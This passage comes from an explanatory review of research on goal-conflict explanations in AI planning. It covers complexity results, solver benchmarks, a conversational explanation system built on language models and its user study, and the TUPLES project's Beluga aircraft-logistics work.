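The solver counts an improvement only if it reaches a set minimum size. The experiments used 0.05, and *Code and Benchmarks for the ICAPS24 paper* (2024) gives this setting for both costs and probabilities. A coarse setting shortens the list, but Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that it removes the formal guarantee. In the flight example, if the program found the 0.752 detour first, it would never add the 0.78 one, which improves storm avoidance by only 0.028 and is worse on traffic and time. The user would then be wrongly told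 that 0.77 is impossible.

### Why explaining can be harder than planning

For ordinary plans, checking a set of properties is in the same complexity class as finding a plan. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that this changes when outcomes depend on chance. Planning is then EXP-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the problem description. Testing one property is no harder, because the program can optimize that measure and compare the result with the threshold. Testing two or more is NEXP-complete. Roughly, a program could check a proposed policy in exponential time, but it might have to search a vast number of candidates to find one that works. Explaining is therefore harder than planning in the worst case, unless EXP and NEXP are the same class, which nobody has ruled out.

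The result holds only for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. If a policy may choose at random, testing any number of properties is again EXP-complete. Random choice makes the problem easier because a program can mix policies in varying proportions to balance one requirement against another.

Allowing random choices would also change the explanations. In the flight example, the policy of flying straight always meets the storm but avoids busy airspace with a probability of at least 0.64. Suppose the pilot tosses a coin before take-off to choose between this policy and the detour that avoids the storm with a probability of 0.752. The probability of avoiding the storm is then 0.376, and the probability of avoiding busy airspace is at least 0.5, which is above the exclusion's limit of 0.36.

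Geißer and colleagues reported in 2020 that the industry did not yet use random flight policies, and that deterministic policies were more acceptable where safety is at stake. Schmalz and Trevizan add that random decisions raise ethical problems in medicine and can make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Allowing only deterministic policies seems right for these uses, but an explanation should mention the restriction, since "impossible" here means impossible without random choices.

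### How often the methods finished

Steinmetz and colleagues tested both methods on 1,047 problems, with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory for each. Most came from nine existing families of planning problems. The researchers turned each original goal into a separate property, with a threshold of 60%, 75% or 90% of the best possible chance of reaching all the goals. They limited the expected cost to between a quarter and three quarters of the cost of the cheapest path to the goal. In another 75 problems, a rescuer searches a grid for two to four possible victims with limited time and fuel. The last 90, called Beluga, are based on a real company's storage of product components, which go into racks before anyone knows which one a production line will request next.

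The table adds up the published results for the I2-dual versions. For comparison, the last column gives results for a leading planner that only looks for the policy most likely to reach the original goal.

| Problems | Total | One combination at a time | Trade-offs first | One at a time, random policies allowed | Planning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine existing families | 882 | 411 | 345 | 488 | 756 |
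| Search and rescue | 75 | 36 | 0 | 67 | 75 |
| Beluga | 90 | 50 | 10 | 54 | 90 |
| All | 1,047 | 497 | 355 | 609 | 921 |

Testing one combination at a time finished on 47% of the problems, and the planner finished on 88%. The comparison is a little unfair, because an explanation requires many tests while the planner solves one problem. Still, a user who can get a policy will often have to do without a complete explanation of the alternatives. Steinmetz and colleagues think the difficulty comes mostly from the extra requirements rather than the ban on random choices. The totals support this, since allowing random policies raises the total only from 497 to 609, although in search and rescue the number nearly doubles.

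Computing the trade-offs first did better in only two of the eleven families, and by small margins. It failed completely on search and rescue because too many compromises were almost identical. On the Beluga problems that both methods solved, it took 773 seconds on average, against 42 for the other method. A simpler version that built the whole state space at once solved 26 Beluga problems instead of 10. Computing the trade-offs first should have an advantage when a user asks many questions in a row, since it does the slow part only once. Steinmetz and colleagues did not test this, so nobody knows how many questions would make the wait worthwhile.

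They did not test the explanations on people either. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues had run a user study of conflict explanations in 2022, but only for plans with known outcomes. "You can't have both" is much easier to understand than "You can't have more than 0.36 of one if you want any of the other", and people may need a picture or a few sample flights to make sense of the second explanation.

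Real flight planning would be harder for the computer as well. Geißer and colleagues calculate fuel and time with a detailed aircraft simulator, which a planner can run but not inspect. They could not use I2-dual, because it needs a full description of the actions to make its estimates. The older I-dual can work with a simulator, but it needs a useful lower bound for every cost, and they had none for the distance flown through storms.

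Solvers have improved since. The algorithm in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) solved 1,264 of 1,290 problems with limits on expected costs, compared with 808 for earlier methods. It combines the costs into one weighted sum, solves the resulting ordinary SSP and adjusts the weights. It may return a random policy, so it can't simply replace the test that Steinmetz and colleagues use. It might still serve as a filter, because if no random policy can satisfy a combination, no deterministic policy can either. The program would then need the slower test only for the combinations that pass.

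## 2025 to 2026: explanations in conversation and in aircraft logistics

Even a fast program leaves the user with a list of conflicts that can be very long. In 2025 Thiébaux and her colleagues in Toulouse began using language models to let people ask questions about the list in their own words and get a short answer. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs*, a workshop paper by Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2025), describes the design. In March 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues published a fuller version with a study of 131 users. Thiébaux co-authored both papers.

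They start from David Smith's 2012 idea that people often don't know exactly what they want when they start planning. The planner should therefore help people settle on their goals but leave the decision to them. The user chooses the goals that the next plan must meet, and the planner returns a plan or finds that none exists. The user then asks questions, changes the goals and tries again. For example, a parent who learns that the children's match rules out cooking dinner may decide that dinner matters less than they thought.

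### How a question becomes an answer

In that family example, the only conflict is between dinner and the match. Suppose the current plan includes shopping and the match, and the parent types, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

1. A language model reads the question along with the lists of goals that the plan meets and misses. It classifies this as a "how" question about dinner, and the interface shows the parent how the system understood it.
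2. A symbolic program looks through the corrections, the smallest sets of goals to give up. They are {dinner} and {match}. Giving up dinner is no help to someone who wants to cook it, so the program returns {match}.
3. Another language model receives this result with the original question and writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

Both language models are copies of GPT-4.1-mini with different instructions and a few worked examples. The conflicts and corrections come from algorithms built on Fast Downward, a conventional planner.

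Earlier work on conflict explanations focused on "why not" questions. Fouilhé and colleagues added others after interviews at a manufacturing company with people who would use a future planning system. For the same plan, the answers are:

| Question | What the program uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is dinner not in the plan? | Conflicts | It clashes with the match. |
| What if I insist on dinner? | Conflicts | You can no longer go to the match. |
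| Can I cook dinner as well? | Conflicts | No. |
| How can I find time for dinner? | Corrections | Give up the match. |

Let $T$ be the goals that the plan meets, $F$ the goals it misses, and $Q$ the missed goals in the question. For the first three questions, the program takes each conflict $K$ that contains only goals from $T$ and $Q$, and removes $Q$ from it:

$$\{K \setminus Q \;:\; K \subseteq T \cup Q\}$$

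If there is no such conflict, the user can have the new goal without giving anything up. For a "how" question, the program takes each correction $R$ that leaves $Q$ alone, and removes the goals that the plan misses anyway:

$$\{R \setminus F \;:\; R \cap Q = \emptyset\}$$

In both cases the program discards any set that contains a smaller one from the same result. When no plan meets the chosen goals, it returns all the conflicts among those goals for "why" and all the corrections for "how".

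The difference between conflicts and corrections matters when a goal has several conflicts. For example, the planetary rover's image conflicts with the soil sample and, separately, with the rock sample. If the plan collects both samples, the answer to "why is there no image?" is {soil} and {rock}, two separate reasons. The answer to "how can I get the image?" is {soil, rock}, because the user must give up both.

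Fouilhé and colleagues write that one set is enough to answer any question. That seems right for "why not" and "how", but not for "what if". A user who hears only that getting the image means losing the soil sample will be surprised to lose the rock sample too. A language model that shortens its answers could easily make this mistake.

Follow-up questions rely on the language model even more, because they can go directly to the model that writes the answers, without a new computation. *IPEXCO* (2025), Eifler and Fouilhé's description of the web platform behind this work, includes a sample dialogue about three conflicts. The user asks whether one goal appears in all of them. The language model replies that taking groceries to the grandmother does, and then confirms that dropping this goal would make the task solvable. Both answers are correct, and anyone can check them by comparing three short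 lists, but few users would try this with 224 conflicts.

### What happened when people used it

Fouilhé and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked them to plan a family's day. There were 19 activities at fixed times, 224 conflicts and one car that only the parent could drive. Each activity was worth one to three points. Participants had 15 minutes to find the achievable combination with the most points, and a better score earned a larger bonus, up to £5. Reaching the maximum of 27 points meant dropping six activities, including the parent's drink with friends, although no activity was worth more.

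The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two interfaces. One offered fixed questions and answered them with simple templates. The other was the chat, which also suggested up to three questions at a time.

| | Templates | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average time, in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |
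| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Correlation between questions asked and score | −0.16 | 0.33 |

The difference in scores is not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the chat helped people choose better. Scores varied so widely that the data fit anything from a disadvantage of about one point for the chat to an advantage of nearly two. Chat users did give significantly higher ratings on the two questions about whether the explanations helped.

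The suggested questions may account for some of those ratings. An extended 2025 version of *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* includes a 70-person pilot in which the chat had no suggestions. Template users did slightly better, though not significantly, and gave higher ratings for helpfulness. Chat users asked 2.5 questions on average, compared with 10.5 for template users. They complained about slow answers and the effort of typing, and they often didn't know what to ask. In the later study, 61.7% of the chat questions came from the suggestion buttons, and half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. The later study didn't test a template interface with suggested questions, which would have shown how much the conversation itself adds. It also used a newer language model and a harder task than the pilot, so the two results aren't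 directly comparable.

Fouilhé and colleagues take the correlation of 0.33, which is statistically significant while the one for templates is not, as some evidence that people who engage with the chat do better. But participants chose how many questions to ask. More motivated people, or those better at this kind of puzzle, may ask more questions and also score higher for other reasons. The correlation is also modest, since the number of questions accounts for only about 11% of the variation in scores. If chat questions raised scores more than template questions did, the chat group should have done better overall, unless something else about the chat held people back. A proper test would limit some users, chosen at random, to a few questions.

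### The missing group without explanations

Fouilhé and colleagues gave both groups explanations because an earlier study had already compared conflict explanations with none. Thiébaux was not involved in that study, which Eifler, Brandao and colleagues published in 2022 as *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They ran three planning tasks with 100 people each, and half of the people could ask why a plan missed a certain property.

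When the task was to plan a family afternoon, with 25 conflicts, people who received explanations scored significantly higher throughout. In a delivery task with 37 conflicts, they scored significantly higher after about 15 minutes. In a Mars rover task with 102 conflicts, their advantage was small and not significant, though it was larger among people who had used the tool before. Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in all three tasks, even the Mars rover task.

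This is decent evidence that conflict explanations can help, but Eifler and colleagues removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question. They couldn't apply the same filter to the other group, so the explanation group may have ended up with more engaged people, which would favour the explanations. The result is also a weak substitute for a control group in the 2026 study, because the benefit was least clear where there were most conflicts, and the 2026 task has 224. The templates might have been no better than no explanation on that task, in which case matching them would be little evidence that the chat helps.

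Participants in the 2022 study who received no explanations also said what they would have liked to know. In about 16% of the answers, they wanted something like conflicts. Another 14% concerned the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. A list of conflicts doesn't answer questions about the rules, and answering them is closer to correcting a user's mental model.

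### What the study leaves open

Participants knew how many points each activity was worth. The points stood in for personal preferences and made scores comparable, but they also removed the problem the system is meant to solve. Someone who already knows the value of every goal can give those values to a planner and let it find the best combination, as Eifler and colleagues acknowledge about their own, similar design. The study therefore tested whether people could search among conflicts, not whether a conversation helps them discover what they want.

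The conditions were easier than they would be in practice. The researchers computed all the conflicts and corrections in advance because this takes a long time. They also switched off the language model that turns a new wish, such as "never bring kids shopping", into a formal goal, so that everyone had the same task. Participants saw which goals each plan met but not the plan itself, so they relied more on the explanations than a real user would.

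The researchers checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the language model had correctly identified both the question type and the goals in 91. Most of the errors were in routing, such as asking for clarification when none was needed. The researchers did not measure whether the final answers were faithful to the program's results. That is a serious gap, because a user who reads only the final sentence can't tell whether the language model left out a conflict. Part of this check could easily be automated by comparing the goals named in the answer with those in the sets the program returned.

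Fouilhé and colleagues present explanations as a way to increase trust. The questionnaire points listed in their appendix cover the difficulty of the task and the usefulness of the question interface, but not trust. A useful interface might well gain people's trust, but this study can't show that it does, or that people would trust a correct answer more than an incorrect one.

### If language models can plan

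The system uses a conventional planner to produce plans because, Fouilhé and colleagues argue, language models cannot reliably solve complex planning problems alone. One paper they cite for this claim contains mostly evidence against it. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new problems from eight standard families. GPT-5 solved 205 of them, and LAMA, a strong conventional planner, solved 204. When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, GPT-5 solved only 152, while LAMA was unaffected.

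Later results support this. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 block-stacking problems and all 48 ball-carrying problems. Fast Downward, the planner used by the conversational system, solved 13 and 7 of them within its five-minute limit, but the researchers had chosen problems that were hard for conventional planners. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 often found the shortest possible plans for stacking blocks.

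The 2025 workshop paper also gave a theoretical argument. Each action turns one state into the next, so a plan is a long chain of functions, and transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a limited ability to compose functions. Despite these limits, the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps, so the claim that language models can't plan is out of date, at least for problems where every action has a known outcome.

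Explaining a conflict requires finding plans and also showing when none exists. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. But the agents used GPT-4o and other models much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, and training can improve this skill. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), a small model trained for this task detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, more than much larger models did, though the problems were not shown to be planning problems. It would be unwise to defend symbolic explainers by assuming that language models will stay bad at recognizing impossible tasks.

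A better defence is that people can check a plan much more easily than a claim that no plan exists. A simple program can run through a plan step by step and reject it if any action is impossible, as Corrêa and colleagues did with every plan in their tests. No such quick check exists for a statement that dinner and the match can't both fit, and every conflict includes a statement of this kind. If a language model judged each conflict correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, there would still be about a 20% chance of at least one mistake among 224 conflicts. The user might then give up a goal unnecessarily and never find out.

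A strong language model could avoid this by calling a planner, or by writing a proof of impossibility for another program to check. Either way, a symbolic program would provide the guarantee, even if the language model did most of the reasoning. Efficiency also matters. Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA on a single processor core and describe language models as orders of magnitude less efficient.

### Planning for the Beluga

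Airbus uses a large transport aircraft called the Beluga to fly aircraft parts between its factories. The parts travel on frames called jigs, which wait in racks until a production line needs them. Optit, an Italian software company, took part in TUPLES, the European project that Thiébaux coordinated. Writing on behalf of Optit in *From OR to Trustworthy AI*, Pozzi (2024) reports that two or three teams plan these operations by hand. They keep a lot of rack space free as a buffer because flights and production demands are uncertain.

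Airbus needed a system that could produce or update a plan covering three to four weeks within 15 minutes, and find a workable plan just as quickly after a disruption. The system also had to offer several options and explain the consequences of "what if" scenarios. To explain these consequences, the project used conflicts between plan properties. For speed, it used GOOSE, a method by Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan that learns from solved problems how to guide a planner's search.

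Thiébaux wrote *An Operator-Centric Trustable Decision-Making Tool for Planning Ground Logistic Operations of Beluga Aircraft* with seven others, and CORDIS lists it as a demonstration at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Eifler is the first author, and the other co-authors include Chen, Hoffmann and Teichteil-Königsbuch. A tool for operators is a more relevant setting for these explanations than a family's day out, because operators know the work and have to live with the plan. Fouilhé and colleagues expect such experts to ask more complex questions than lay users and to benefit more from a chat. That is plausible, but a demonstration shows only that a tool runs, and a study with operators would be needed to show whether they make better decisions with it.

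The project also organized a public competition on the Beluga problem, part of which concerned explainability. According to Pozzi, Optit helped build a platform that runs the competitors' programs and displays a leaderboard. This suits planning, because a computer can check whether a plan works and how good it is. Explanations are harder to score this way, because a program can verify that a conflict is real, but only people can judge whether an answer about jigs and racks is useful to an operator.

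### What TUPLES reported about users and trust

TUPLES included psychologists, who studied trust more directly than the planning researchers did. By March 2024 the partners had talked to future users in some of the test cases about their expectations and what would affect their trust, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. In 2025 Sofia Morandini and colleagues published a card-sorting study of users' views on explainability in aerospace manufacturing. Thiébaux was not a co-author.

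For waste collection, Pozzi lists a study of whether people's trust depends more on the quality of the result or on whether the system agrees with them. This matters for any planner that explains its decisions, because if agreement counts for more, people will trust a system that confirms their mistakes and reject one that corrects them. Pozzi's slides give no findings from the study.

The project also produced a self-assessment survey that developers of planning systems can use to compare their product with EU guidelines on trustworthy AI. The guidelines cover human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental effects, and accountability. Filling in the survey may prompt developers to think about explanations before the system reaches its users. However, developers are assessing their own work, so a good result does not replace testing the system with the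 people who will depend on it.

In its final summary, TUPLES (2026) lists 68 publications, more than 50 of them in leading journals and conferences, and reports that the project tried its methods on the test cases in a laboratory. The methods include interactive explanations that let users steer a planner towards a solution they prefer. The summary has no figures on whether those users came to trust the planners more or could tell a good plan from a bad one.
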